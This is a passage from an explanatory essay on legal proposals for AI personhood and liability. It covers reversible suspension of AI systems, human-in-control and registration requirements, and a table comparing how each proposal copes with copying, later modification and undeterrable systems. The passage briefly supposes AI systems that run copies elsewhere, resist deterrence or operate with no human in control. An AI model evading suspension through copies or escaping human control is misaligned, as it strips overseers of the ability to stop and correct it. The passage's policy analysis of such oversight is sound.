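Rights would not necessarily prevent people from switching a system off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could allow reversible suspension, in which somebody stops the system but saves its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its current state. They think this would be lawful in almost every situation where safety required it, even if the system had the fundamental rights of a natural person. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension would stop a system that could not be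 deterred, provided no copy was running elsewhere.

### Requiring a human in control

Hoel and Aguirre reject both natural and company-style personhood for today's leading AI systems. They warn that machine corporations could lead people to lose control of AI. Their recommendations include control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read. Chesterman also opposes personhood for present systems, though he accepts that legislatures could grant it. He would instead make the systems' code traceable and impose strict duties to oversee them. For the future, he lists options ranging from reserving personhood for humans and their institutions to setting international standards that would stop one country from acting alone.

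The table tests these proposals and the earlier ones on copying, later changes and deterrence.

| Proposal | If somebody copies the software | If somebody changes it later | If penalties do not deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solum's AI trustee | The trust property stays with the appointed trustee | The trust would need to approve the new version | Insurance can still pay the beneficiaries |
| Registration, as in Leibo and colleagues | The copy has no registration but may still run | The registrar must decide whether it is the same system | A court can revoke the registration, which works only if others check it |
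| Contract and property rights, as in Salib and Goldstein | It is unclear which copies hold the rights | The new version may not value the bargain | The main argument fails |
| Legal identity, as in Alexander and colleagues | The copy may be a new individual with its own rights | It may no longer be the same individual | Suspension is possible, but deletion is hard to justify |
| Acting for others without personhood, as in Chesterman | Whoever uses the copy is responsible for it | The user is still responsible | Penalties fall on people |
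| Human control and registration, as in Hoel and Aguirre | Each copy needs a human in control | The register needs updating | Penalties can fall on the human |

The last two proposals do best because they do not depend on how the software responds to penalties, but they still have gaps. The human in control may have no money, or may own the AI system through a company with a liability shield, as in Brensing's pilot. She might also be a figurehead who approves decisions without reading them. She therefore needs real power to stop the system, and Tom needs her to be insured or personally liable. Readable decisions would help Tom prove that somebody was careless, provided the records were accurate.

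If a state did impose all these conditions, AI personhood might not add much. A human who controls an AI system can already run it through an ordinary company. Personhood would be most useful for systems that no human controls, but the state would have to find such a system's money, identify the right copy and stop it without anyone's help.
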